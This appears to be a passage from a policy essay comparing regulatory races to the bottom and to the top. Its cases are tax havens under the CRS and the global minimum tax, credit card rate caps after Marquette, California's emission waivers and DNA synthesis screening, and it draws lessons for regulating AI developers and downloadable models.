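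Other countries wanted the same information. In 2013 the G20 endorsed automatic exchange as a global standard. The following year the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that drafts many international tax rules, turned it into the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Banks, insurers and asset managers identify customers who live abroad and report their balances, interest, dividends and sales to the local tax authority. That authority sends the data to the customer's home country every year, whether or not anyone there suspects wrongdoing. Exchanges began in 2017, and Switzerland and most other countries joined in 2018. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory research institute.

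Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the CRS reduced cross-border deposits in havens by 11.5%. They compared havens with other countries, where the CRS gave depositors no reason to withdraw money. The fall is about as small as the one that followed the 2009 treaties, but their data end in 2017, before most countries had exchanged any account information. Deposits are also an incomplete measure of success, because they don't change when an evader starts paying tax on the money but leaves it abroad.

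The Danish study by Boas and colleagues avoids that problem. They matched about 650,000 foreign bank reports a year with Danish tax records. To see whether people were bringing money home, they compared transfers from people's own haven accounts with transfers from other people's haven accounts, which are mostly ordinary payments such as wages and fees. Both moved similarly until 2012. After the OECD and G20 announced the new system, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others, almost entirely because of the richest 1%.

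Boas and colleagues estimate what happened to the wealth that Danes would otherwise have kept hidden abroad:

- About 40% returned to Denmark.
- About 20% stayed abroad, but its owners now declare it.
- About 10% is still undeclared, but the tax authority can see it and could collect the tax through audits.
- About 30% remains out of reach.

They therefore estimate that offshore evasion fell by about 70%, which includes some tax that Denmark had yet to collect. They also cite newer studies from France, South Africa and Colombia that found large improvements.

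Denmark has a well-funded tax authority. *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, warns that poorer countries may gain less because they can't process as many reports. Research that Parrinello summarises found that strong enforcement by havens increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no detectable effect. The wealth that havens report is still about 40% below estimates of what they hold.

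Evaders have also found gaps within the system. Denmark received no bank report in close to 30% of cases in which Danes moved money to or from their own foreign accounts. A bank on the Isle of Man left smaller firms to report 81% of the wealth it held for customers from CRS countries, and in such arrangements the customer sometimes controls the reporting firm. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which the CRS does not cover. Many governments have agreed to exchange data on property and crypto-assets too, but these exchanges are not due to start until 2028.

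### The United States outside the standard

The United States has not joined the CRS. It sends its FATCA partners some information, but less than it demands from them. Denmark, for example, receives data on interest and dividends under FATCA but not on account balances. Parrinello calls the United States the world's largest financial centre, so an evader who moves money there still has the convenience of a big banking system.

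Casi and colleagues found that the United States became an attractive place for cross-border deposits once the CRS was in place. Boas and colleagues are less worried, writing that the participation of all large offshore centres left "no obvious hole". The Danish results suggest that the gap left by the United States matters less than its size implies. Rich Danes could have moved their hidden savings there, and some may have, but far more of the money was repatriated or declared for tax than had been anywhere after 2009. A US account was probably a less secure hiding place than an old Swiss one, since the US government already shared some data and could decide to share more.

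No other country has threatened American banks with a tax on payments, as the United States did to foreign banks through FATCA. *A Call to Action* (Spengel, Casi and colleagues, 2019) argued that governments should press the United States to join. But a government that taxed payments to American banks would risk its own banks' access to dollars. The threat that made small havens comply works only if the country making it has enough leverage, and no country has enough leverage over the United States.

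### Falling tax rates and shifted profits

The average statutory company tax rate across countries has fallen from about 40% in 1980 to a little under 24% now. Companies' actual tax bills fell by less than this suggests, because many governments removed deductions at the same time. Havens don't explain the whole fall, since large countries also cut their rates to attract factories and offices from each other. Still, the common standard clearly moved, which did not happen when Delaware became the most popular place for American companies to incorporate.

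The best-known estimate of how much profit tax havens attract comes from the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman. They noticed that foreign-owned companies in havens make far more profit per euro of wages than local companies do, while in high-tax countries foreign-owned companies are, if anything, less profitable than local ones. If the excess in havens is profit that multinationals moved there on paper, they shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries in 2015, or more than $600 billion.

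The estimate assumes that the whole excess was shifted, but a foreign-owned drug factory may also earn more than a local bakery because it uses expensive machines and needs few workers. The accounting scholars Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson also showed that US statistics on foreign subsidiaries can count the same profit twice when one subsidiary owns another. Their correction cut a different researcher's estimate of the US tax lost to profit shifting from 30–45% of company tax revenue to 4–13%. It does not apply directly to the 36%, which is based on data from several countries, but it shows how sensitive such figures are to the way profits are counted.

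Few economists doubt that companies shift profits on a large scale, and the dispute is mainly about the amount. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) cites studies of individual companies in France, Britain and the United States that confirm the role of tax havens.

### How other countries collect what a haven does not

The global minimum tax, also known as Pillar Two, took effect in its first countries in 2024. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. If a group pays less than that somewhere, a top-up tax makes up the difference:

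top-up tax = (15% − t) × (P − S)

Here *t* is the group's effective tax rate in the country, *P* is its profit there, and *S* is an exempt amount that depends on its wages and physical assets there. The exemption protects businesses with real operations in the country but does little for a subsidiary that has only a mailing address and some patents.

The country with the low rate may collect the top-up itself. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

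Suppose a French group books €100 million of profit in a tax haven where it has no staff or buildings, and the haven taxes that profit at 3%. The top-up tax is 12% of the profit, or €12 million. The table shows who gets the money, and how the result differs for a group with an American parent under the exemption that began in 2026.

| Group and haven's policy | Haven collects | Others collect under the minimum tax | Total |
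|---|---|---|---|
| French group, no minimum tax anywhere | €3m | €0 | €3m |
| French group, haven stays out | €3m | €12m | €15m |
| French group, haven charges its own top-up | €15m | €0 | €15m |
| US group from 2026, haven stays out | €3m | €0 | €3m, plus any US tax |
| US group from 2026, haven charges its own top-up | €15m | €0 | €15m, plus any US tax |

Once other countries have the tax, the haven can no longer offer the French group a 3% rate. It can only choose whether the extra €12 million goes to its own treasury or another country's, so staying out loses it revenue and attracts hardly any customers. In 2009, by contrast, havens that signed few treaties took business from those that signed many.

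Profit shifting still saves tax, though less than before. At France's 25% rate, the group would owe €25 million if it booked the profit at home. Moving the profit to the haven used to save €22 million and now saves €10 million.

### The minimum tax in 2026

World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment* counted 57 countries that had taken steps to introduce the minimum tax and ten more that were in the process of doing so. Others are still joining, including Saudi Arabia, which will charge its own 15% top-up from January 2027 (Ata, 2026, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*).

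Several well-known low-tax jurisdictions now collect the top-up tax themselves. Ireland expects €5 billion from the higher rate next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey reported a "massive windfall" in September, according to Guernsey Press' *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a Financial Times interview in which Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the tax.

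Bermuda also expects a windfall, but its number of exempted companies, which do business mainly outside the island, fell below 10,000 in late 2025 for the first time in at least six years. *Exempt company numbers drop as tax kicks in* (Kent, 2026) links the fall to the island's new company tax because of the timing. That tax covers only very large groups, so it may not explain much of the decline.

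The OECD estimates that the minimum tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion worldwide in its first year, or 2.4–3.4% of all company tax receipts, according to a news report carried by WDEZ, an American radio station. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD paper, compared groups just above the tax's €750 million threshold with groups just below it. The larger groups faced higher effective tax rates, and there was little sign that they cut investment or jobs. The method is convincing for groups near the threshold, but the biggest profit shifters are many times larger and may behave differently.

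Revenue has been much lower than the OECD once expected. *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the result with an earlier forecast of 6.5–8.1% of company tax receipts. It says the forecast relied on old data that overstated profit shifting, assumed that nearly every country would take part and ignored many exemptions. The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey, whom Speck also quotes, thinks the tax should be judged by whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits, not by revenue in havens. The OECD study suggests that at least some multinationals do pay more. The arithmetic also suggests that they have less reason to shift profits, but Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes companies restructuring to get around the rules.

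Countries may also compete in other ways. A government that can't offer a large company a very low tax rate can still offer a subsidy or a tax credit for research. The countries in the agreement allowed more of this in January 2026, when they approved a new exemption for tax incentives tied to real activity.

### The exemption for American companies

The same package exempted American multinationals from much of the minimum tax. President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the agreement in January 2025, but other countries could still have used the undertaxed profits rule to collect from American companies the top-up tax that the United States chose not to charge. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the rule, but dropped the plan after the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to an exemption in June 2025.

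The wider group of 147 countries approved this "side-by-side" arrangement on 5 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), it exempts corporate groups with American parent companies from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that US law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits adequately. Any country with similar laws can qualify in principle, but according to RSM, an accounting network, only the United States did at the time.

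American companies still owe US tax on foreign profits, but the US rules average the taxes a group pays in different countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes in a haven. The global minimum tax does not allow this because it tests the group's tax rate in each country separately.

Havens can still charge American groups their own top-up tax despite the exemption, as the law firm Weil explains in *OECD inclusive framework reaches agreement on Pillar Two side by side package*. Ireland can still collect 15% from the American drug and technology companies that book large profits there. But it can no longer count on other countries to collect the money if it doesn't. A haven that scraps its top-up can once again offer American groups lower taxes, and other havens may feel pressure to follow. Multinationals from elsewhere also have a new reason to move their headquarters to the United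 States.

The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* presents the package as a way to preserve the minimum tax. The package includes an evidence review meant to keep competition fair, and it keeps domestic top-up taxes as a main way for countries to protect their tax base. *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief by Milin and Georges for a group that campaigns against tax havens, calls the result fragmented and flawed but better than abandoning the tax.

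A single country that stays out can undermine the others' rules if they cannot reach its customers, as the least cooperative havens showed after 2009. Staying out matters much less if the others can tax those customers or cut off the country's banks. Guernsey could not have kept its multinationals' tax bills low by refusing to join, but the United States could, because other countries wanted access to its market and feared retaliation. A permissive AI developer in a small country would be in Guernsey's position if it needed customers abroad. A developer backed by a powerful government might win an exemption, and other countries would then have to decide whether to risk a trade dispute by enforcing their rules.

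## South Dakota's interest rates and California's car emissions

No higher authority could settle the dispute over the global minimum tax, but Congress and the federal courts decide which American state's law governs a sale across state lines. Their decisions have let single states loosen or tighten standards nationwide. South Dakota, with fewer than 700,000 people, helped end most limits on credit card interest in the early 1980s. California, the most populous state, has pushed carmakers toward cleaner cars since the 1960s.

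### The Marquette decision

Until the late 1970s, nearly every state capped the interest on consumer loans. The caps caused little conflict between states while people borrowed from local banks, but a bank could mail credit cards to customers in any state.

The First National Bank of Omaha, in Nebraska, began seeking card customers in Minnesota. Nebraska let it charge 18% a year on balances under $1,000, while Minnesota's cap was 12%. Minnesota let its banks charge an annual fee to make up for the lower interest, and the Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis set its fee at $10. Marquette lost 40% of its cardholders as a result, according to the historian Vanatta (2015) in *Citibank, Credit Cards, and the Local Politics of National Consumer Finance*. It then sued to hold the Nebraska bank's card programme to Minnesota's cap.

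The looser law was better for some customers. A Minnesotan who owed $500 all year would have paid $90 in interest on the Nebraska card, compared with $70 in interest and fees on Marquette's. But someone who paid the bill in full each month would have paid nothing for the Nebraska card and $10 for Marquette's. The Nebraska card was cheaper for anyone whose balance averaged less than about $167.

The National Bank Act of 1864 lets a federally chartered bank charge the interest allowed in the state where it is "located". Minnesota argued that a bank was located in any state where it systematically sought customers, at least for its card business. In December 1978 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed (text from FindLaw). Justice William Brennan wrote that a bank is located in the state named in its founding certificate. The Omaha bank approved customers, issued cards and collected payments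 in Nebraska, and Minnesotans had always been free to travel there for a loan. Brennan accepted that the ruling might weaken state caps on interest rates but left that problem to Congress.

### Citibank moves to South Dakota

The decision attracted little notice until Citibank used it. The New York bank had mailed Visa offers across the country in 1977, and four million people accepted. New York capped the bank's interest rates at 12–18%, depending on the balance, and a court had ruled the bank's attempt to charge a monthly fee illegal.

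Vanatta's figures from Visa show that bank card margins were thin. In June 1978 the average bank card business earned 19% of its outstanding balances a year. It spent 7.7% on processing, lost 1.7% to fraud and bad debts, and paid 7% for the money it lent, which left 2.6%. If it had paid 10% for that money, it would have lost 0.4%. Citibank expected its own cost of money to pass 10% by late 1979, and market rates then rose much further.

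Federal law allowed Citibank to open a bank in another state only if that state invited it. Its lawyers narrowed the choice to Missouri and South Dakota, and Missouri's bankers blocked the move. South Dakota had already voted in January 1980 to exempt regulated lenders from its interest-rate cap, because high market rates had made local loans unprofitable. Citibank approached the governor the following month. On 12 March the legislature passed the "Citibank Bill" by a combined vote of 97–3.

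The bill protected South Dakota's own bankers by limiting a newcomer to one office, run in a way unlikely to attract local customers. Citibank opened in Sioux Falls in 1981, and after seven years it had 3,462 employees there, according to the Chicago Fed. South Dakota gained the jobs while most of the borrowers lived elsewhere, much as a tax haven collects revenue on profits made in other countries.

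### Other states' caps and card rates

Delaware passed an almost identical law in 1981. Its governor promised to make the state "the Luxembourg of the United States", according to Bunk's *When South Dakota became the new Cayman Islands for banks and finance*.

Estimates differ on how many states followed South Dakota. Vanatta writes that 44 had loosened or lifted their caps by 1983. DeMuth (1986), in *The Case Against Credit Card Interest Rate Regulation*, counted 34 between 1979 and mid-1985, of which 18 relaxed their limits on card interest and 16 repealed them. Hall (2024), in *Credit Cards and Retail Firms*, counts 14 repeals by 1983, which is consistent with DeMuth's figure. Most states therefore loosened or repealed their caps, but fewer than half repealed them.

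This looks like a race to the bottom, though competition was not the only cause. High inflation would have put pressure on the caps anyway, as it did in South Dakota before Citibank called. But Iowa, which had fought the Omaha bank in its own courts, abolished its limit on bank card interest in 1984, when market rates were already well below their 1981 peak. Iowa's governor wrote to a bank in Washington State to advertise the change. South Dakota itself came under pressure in 1991, when legislators cut the tax on bank income above $500 million because they worried that Citibank might leave for Nevada or Delaware.

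By 2003, almost three-quarters of American credit card loans came from states with just 4% of the population. Banks had moved to these states and mailed the new terms to borrowers, who had not sought out the laxest state the way tax evaders seek out a haven. South Dakota's rule therefore changed average exposure (the terms borrowers typically got) as well as the access floor (the laxest terms they could find).

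According to Bunk, Citibank's customers paid 12–18% interest before the move and 19.8% plus a $20 annual fee after it. The average card rate across all banks rose from 17.8% in August 1981 to 18.7% a year later and stayed there for three years, even though the prime rate, a benchmark for business loans, fell from a peak of 20.5% to 9.5%. The Consumer Federation of America took this as evidence that competition was not working. DeMuth, whose research was commissioned by the American Bankers Association, Visa and MasterCard, argued that the market was highly competitive. He noted that banks were issuing cards to riskier customers as their margins grew.

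The old caps had not always kept rates down. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, found that in the early 1980s many banks charged exactly the state maximum even where competition could have produced a lower rate. The cap let them settle on a price without discussing it. This coordination became harder to sustain as the market became national.

Looser rules also helped some people who never borrowed on a card. Hall compared states that had strict caps before 1978, where bank cards then spread faster, with states that had lax ones. Shops lent about 20% less to their customers, which saved them the cost of checking credit and chasing debts. The net number of new clothing shops rose by about 4%, and Hall estimates that retail prices fell by 0.66%.

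### The federal reply in 2009

Congress did not restore the caps on interest rates, but in 2009 it passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act, which applies to consumer cards wherever the bank is based. The law stops banks from charging a fee for exceeding the credit limit unless the customer has agreed to such fees in advance. Banks must give 45 days' notice of a rate increase, and the law limits when they can apply the new rate to money already borrowed. Monthly statements must show how long it would take to clear the debt with only minimum payments.

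Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, measured the results with data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. The law did not cover small-business cards, which the same banks issued in much the same way, so these could serve as a comparison:

effect = (change for consumer cards) − (change for small-business cards)

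The subtraction removes anything that affected both kinds of card, such as the recession. The limits on fees cut consumers' borrowing costs by 1.6% of their average balances a year. On the $744 billion that Americans owed on their cards in early 2010, that saves $11.9 billion a year. Borrowing costs fell most for people with low credit scores, by 5.3%. The new information on statements saved at most $57 million a year.

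Critics had expected banks to recover the lost fees through higher interest or to lend less. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of either. Their best estimate is that the share recovered through interest was about zero, though the data could not rule out a share as high as 61%. They also had only two years of data after the law took effect, too little to show whether banks eventually left the market. Still, a common federal standard raised protection at a cost that banks seem largely to have absorbed. Banks could not avoid the standard by moving to a laxer state, as they could with a strict state law.

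### Rate caps and opt-outs in 2026

The average rate on card accounts that pay interest is now 22.36%, according to *Credit card cap* (Higham, 2026). In January 2026 President Trump called for a 10% cap to start on January 20, but the date passed without one. Bipartisan bills would impose such a cap temporarily. A separate bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren would let states enforce their own caps on credit card rates, which would undo much of Marquette.

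After winning control of the Senate in November, Democrats planned to introduce a 10% cap on credit card interest rates, according to R Street Institute's *A 10% Cap On Credit Card Rates Will Exacerbate Affordability Issues* (2026). Trump said on 21 November that he would work with them on a cap, Chris Williams reported in *Trump pledges to work with Democrats to cap credit card interest rates* (2026).

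A household that owes $8,000 would save about $1,000 a year under a 10% cap. But banks say they would close accounts and cut credit limits for riskier customers. Some of those customers might then turn to payday loans, which can cost around 400% a year. A strict rule for one product can therefore send people to a worse one that it doesn't cover. This objection is stronger against a 10% cap than it was against the CARD Act, because banks earn far more from interest than from the fees that Congress limited.

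States can also resist out-of-state lenders in a narrower way. In 1980 Congress gave state-chartered banks the same right to export their home state's rates that federally chartered banks had under Marquette, but it let each state opt out. An opt-out does not affect federally chartered banks such as Citibank, and it matters mainly for online lenders that work with small state-chartered banks.

Oregon caps interest at 36%, but since 2020 lenders have made more than 31,000 loans there above the cap, worth at least $61 million, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Lawsuit Could Undo Oregon's Ban on High Interest Predatory Loans* (2026). The state passed an opt-out law this year for loans of $50,000 or less, and three trade groups sued in June, according to PYMNTS's *Trade Groups Sue Oregon Over Law That Could Reshape Interstate Lending* (2026).

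Federal appeals judges sounded sceptical of Colorado's opt-out at a hearing in August, according to Berry (2026), in *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps*. States can opt out only for loans "made" within their borders, and the banks argue that a loan is made where the lender is. The court is deciding where a loan takes place, a question that also came up in Marquette nearly fifty years ago.

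### California's waiver

Federal law takes the opposite approach to cars. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but in 1967 Congress made an exception for California. Los Angeles had severe smog, and the state had set its own emission standards before the federal government did.

California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver each time it wants to enforce a new set of standards. The state has to determine that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA must then grant the waiver unless it finds one of three faults:

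- California's determination was arbitrary.
- The state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with the Act's requirements, for example because they leave carmakers too little time to develop the technology.

A state could not get a waiver to allow dirtier cars. Since 1977, other states with air quality problems have been able to adopt California's standards, but they must copy them exactly and give carmakers at least two years' notice. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, and each state that chooses California's enlarges the market for cleaner cars.

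Federal standards have often followed California's. California's first limits on exhaust fumes applied to 1966 models, and similar national limits applied to 1968 models. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits, starting with 1994 models, to roughly the level California had set for 1993. California adopted the country's first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2004, and the Obama administration later negotiated national standards that California agreed to accept in place of its own.

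### Why carmakers built to the stricter standard

The political scientist David Vogel named this pattern the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, contrasting it with the "Delaware effect", the race to the bottom that critics saw in American company law. In Vogel's account, a large, rich market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere because outside producers want to sell in it. Once they have paid to meet the strict standard, they have less reason to oppose it at home and may even want it imposed on their competitors.

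The effect needs a market-access rule in a market too large to abandon. It also works best if making two versions is expensive. Suppose the stricter standard adds *c* to the cost of each car, the company sells *N* cars a year in states with the looser standard, and a second version costs *F* a year in extra engineering, testing and stock. Building every car to the strict standard is cheaper if

cN < F

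Suppose a company sells 200,000 cars of one model a year, 30% of them in strict states, and *F* is $20 million. If the cleaner equipment costs $100 a car, fitting it to the other 140,000 cars costs $14 million, so the company builds one version. If the equipment costs $200 a car, fitting it to them costs $28 million, so the company builds two. But if more states adopt the strict standard and strict states account for 60% of sales, only 80,000 other cars need the $200 equipment. That costs $16 million, so one version is cheaper again.

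For years carmakers sold "49-state" cars alongside cleaner versions for California, which suggests that the market alone did not always spread California's standard. Much of the rise in standards came from other states copying California and from Congress. Carmakers often supported a single national standard, even a stricter one, because it spared them from planning for two. In 2019, when the first Trump administration was preparing to weaken the federal greenhouse gas rules, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet tougher ones nationwide.

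Electric cars fit the theory less well. California's rules require a certain share of each company's sales to be zero-emission vehicles, so a company can comply by sending its electric cars to the states that require them. Fiat Chrysler at first sold its electric Fiat 500 only in California and Oregon. In 2014 its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, asked people not to buy the car because the company lost $14,000 on each one.

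Another objection draws on the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between standards for products and standards for how companies make them. A government can keep a dirty car off its roads, but a car from a dirty factory looks the same as one from a clean factory. Competition may therefore push standards for factories down even while it pushes standards for cars up.

### The revocation of 2025

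In December 2024 the EPA granted a waiver for a rule that would end sales of new petrol-only cars in California by 2035. Eleven other states had adopted the rule, and with California they made up about 30% of the US car market. The main carmakers' association called the targets unachievable and supported efforts to cancel the waiver.

On 12 June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions of Congress that revoked this waiver and two others for heavy trucks. Congress had used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house overturn a recent agency rule. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that a waiver is not a rule under the Act, and the Senate's parliamentarian had agreed. The Act also bars an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

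California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had used the Act unlawfully. Their case is difficult because the Act restricts court review of actions taken under it. In August 2025 four truck makers sued California to escape a 2023 agreement in which they had promised to follow its truck rules even if the state lost its authority to enforce them. In October a federal judge temporarily blocked California from enforcing that agreement.

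The resolutions left the Clean Air Act's waiver system in place, so California can still seek waivers for other rules. But its influence over carmakers depends on federal permission, no matter how large its market is. South Dakota's influence over credit cards also depended on federal law, and Congress could have ended it.

### Whose rule applies to an AI model

A bank issuing credit cards from Sioux Falls could charge borrowers in every other state the interest rates South Dakota allowed. But a car built in Michigan has to meet California's emissions rule before a dealer can sell it new in California. So a lax state can help companies escape stricter rules elsewhere only when the seller's home rule applies, and in that case it just has to attract suppliers.

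The law can treat an AI service that runs on the developer's own servers like a car sold in California. The customer's government can require the service to meet local rules, as the EU does with AI image tools, and can fine a developer that refuses or block its payments. But this treatment is a legal choice, and a court could instead decide that a chatbot's answer is supplied where the developer is based, which would repeat the result in Marquette.

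Even if the buyer's rule applies, it may not spread as California's did. A developer can check where customers are and turn on a filter only in the country with the stricter rule, so *F* is low and separate versions are cheap. The rule then protects that country's ordinary users but does little for anyone else, and a determined person can evade the filter by disguising their location. Safeguards trained into the model are more likely to spread, because training and testing a second model costs much more than adding a filter.

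A downloaded model is closer to the South Dakota credit card. The developer chooses its safeguards under the rules of its home country, and users everywhere download the model with those safeguards. Other governments can still regulate local companies that offer the model to the public, but a private copy doesn't pass through a port or dealership where anyone could inspect it. A downloaded model is also harder to correct. Congress could change the terms of existing card accounts in 2009 because the banks still controlled them, but a developer doesn't control copies that people have already downloaded.

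## DNA synthesis: screening by most sellers but not all

Unlike a downloaded AI model, synthetic DNA passes through a company that can inspect each order. A laboratory sends the company a gene sequence over the internet, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Short strands arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). A typical gene-length order costs $70–$210, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a think-tank essay by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. Researchers use the DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies.

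The same service could help someone build a virus. In 2002, scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from commercially available DNA, without starting from live virus. Four years later, a reporter from The Guardian had a small fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how such episodes led companies to check their orders more systematically.

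DNA synthesis is the older market that most resembles AI misuse, because a person planning an attack needs a lax seller only once. A shipowner, by contrast, needs a lax registry for as long as the ship sails.

### How sellers check an order

Screening software compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. The core of each database is sequences from pathogens and toxins that governments already control, such as the American "select agents". If the software finds a match, an expert at the company decides whether to fill the order, ask the customer for more information or refuse. False alarms are common, and companies do not all use the same database. IFP says no government has yet issued a sufficiently detailed standard for which sequences to flag.

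Sellers also check customers, because a sequence alone can't show who should have it. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent standards agree that a company should verify every customer's identity. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the company should also check that the customer and the intended use are legitimate. This can mean looking up the person's employer, publications and any sanctions, which is slow. IFP cites a study in which checks cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate.

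### The consortium of 2009

In 2009 the industry came close to adopting a weaker standard. A group of German firms had drafted a code under which human experts would review suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed replacing the experts with an automatic comparison of orders against a preset list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and by September the two companies had withdrawn the plan.

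That November they founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with three other companies, and its protocol also required expert review. So the cheaper standard failed even though two market leaders had backed it. The US government was drafting its own guidance at the time, which may have given the companies another reason to show they could regulate themselves.

In IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the consortium's five founders claimed to have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A later consortium statement in SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* says the group has "grown to represent" approximately 80%. Both claims come from the consortium, and they are hard to reconcile unless companies outside it expanded as fast as it did.

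Share of capacity is also a poor guide to how many sellers a misuser could try. The consortium had 23 members in 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), while IFP counts roughly 200 gene synthesis providers worldwide, so most sellers are probably outside the consortium even if its members make most of the DNA. A third of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU.

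In most places, no law requires non-members to screen, though some do so voluntarily. Non-members can still be penalised for supplying a controlled sequence to someone without authorisation or for breaking export rules. Membership is not a strong guarantee of screening, since a company has to demonstrate when it joins that it can screen but never has to pass another test.

### Whether one unscreened seller is enough

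If people who want to misuse synthetic DNA can easily find a company that doesn't check orders, screening by 80% of the market barely limits their access. IFP rejects this weakest-link argument because, besides blocking orders, screening can deter people from trying and alert the police to those who do.

The essay compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars were equipped. The comparison is imperfect because a DNA company has to question its customers to check them, so buyers may be able to tell which companies are strict. LoJack also led police to the thief, whereas a DNA company may do no more than refuse the order.

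IFP's authors worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model of a buyer who may try several sellers. A simplified version shows what the disagreement turns on. Let

- *c* be the share of sellers that screen,
- *e* be the chance that a seller that screens catches a dangerous order,
- *r* be the chance that a buyer, once caught, is arrested or gives up.

A buyer who picks sellers at random, and keeps trying until one of these things happens, gets the DNA with probability

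P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

The numerator is the chance of success on any one attempt, and the denominator allows for buyers who fail and try again. If failure has no consequences, *r* is 0, and *P* is 100% as long as there is any gap, however many sellers screen. The table assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, but the numbers are only illustrative.

| Sellers that screen | Failure has no consequences | Half of failures end the attempt | Half of failures end the attempt, and half of buyers know a seller that doesn't screen |
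|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 85% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 18% |

In the middle column, each further increase in coverage helps more than the last. In IFP's fuller model, too, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly once more than 50–60% of companies screen. The essay sets a target of 80% by 2030 but says nothing special happens at that point.

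In the last column, where half of buyers know which sellers don't screen, screening by 80% of sellers still leaves a 72% chance of success. Most of the benefit comes only when the last few companies start screening. IFP therefore wants to keep buyers uncertain about which companies screen, and it opposes public lists of those that do. Such lists would help honest companies win customers, but would also show misusers which companies to avoid.

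There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, which could mean that screening deters people or that hardly anyone has tried. Some scientists think buying DNA is easier than turning it into a working pathogen, which takes skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. If they are right, the danger from one careless seller is smaller than the weakest-link argument implies.

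### Tests of the sellers

The best-known test supports the pessimists. The MIT biologist Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that his team had ordered DNA from 38 companies and that 36 had shipped DNA they should have stopped. According to Epstein and colleagues, twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium. Only two of the 38 did not ship, so at least ten members must have done so. The access floor was therefore low inside the consortium as well as outside it.

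The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Esvelt described the customer in less reassuring terms in his testimony. If the consortium is right, the test shows how much sellers trust a well-known university, and a stranger might have had more difficulty getting the orders filled.

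Other tests reached similar conclusions to Esvelt's, but outsiders can't check them because the organisers have not published the results, partly to avoid revealing which sellers are vulnerable. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a test of providers that EBRC, an American research consortium, planned for 2024 and 2025. IFP's authors worked on one study with EBRC and reviewed evidence from two others. They say this work confirms that screening across the industry is too weak to stop a determined buyer.

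### Why members kept screening

Screening costs money, and its share of the total cost has risen as DNA has become cheaper. A manual check on a new customer, at $14.04, would equal 7% to 20% of a typical gene-length order. A company that skips the check can charge less or keep the difference. IFP adds that most of the benefit of screening goes to the public, and that misused DNA would be hard to trace back to its maker. The consortium grew from five companies to 23, even though on this reasoning members should have been tempted to leave.

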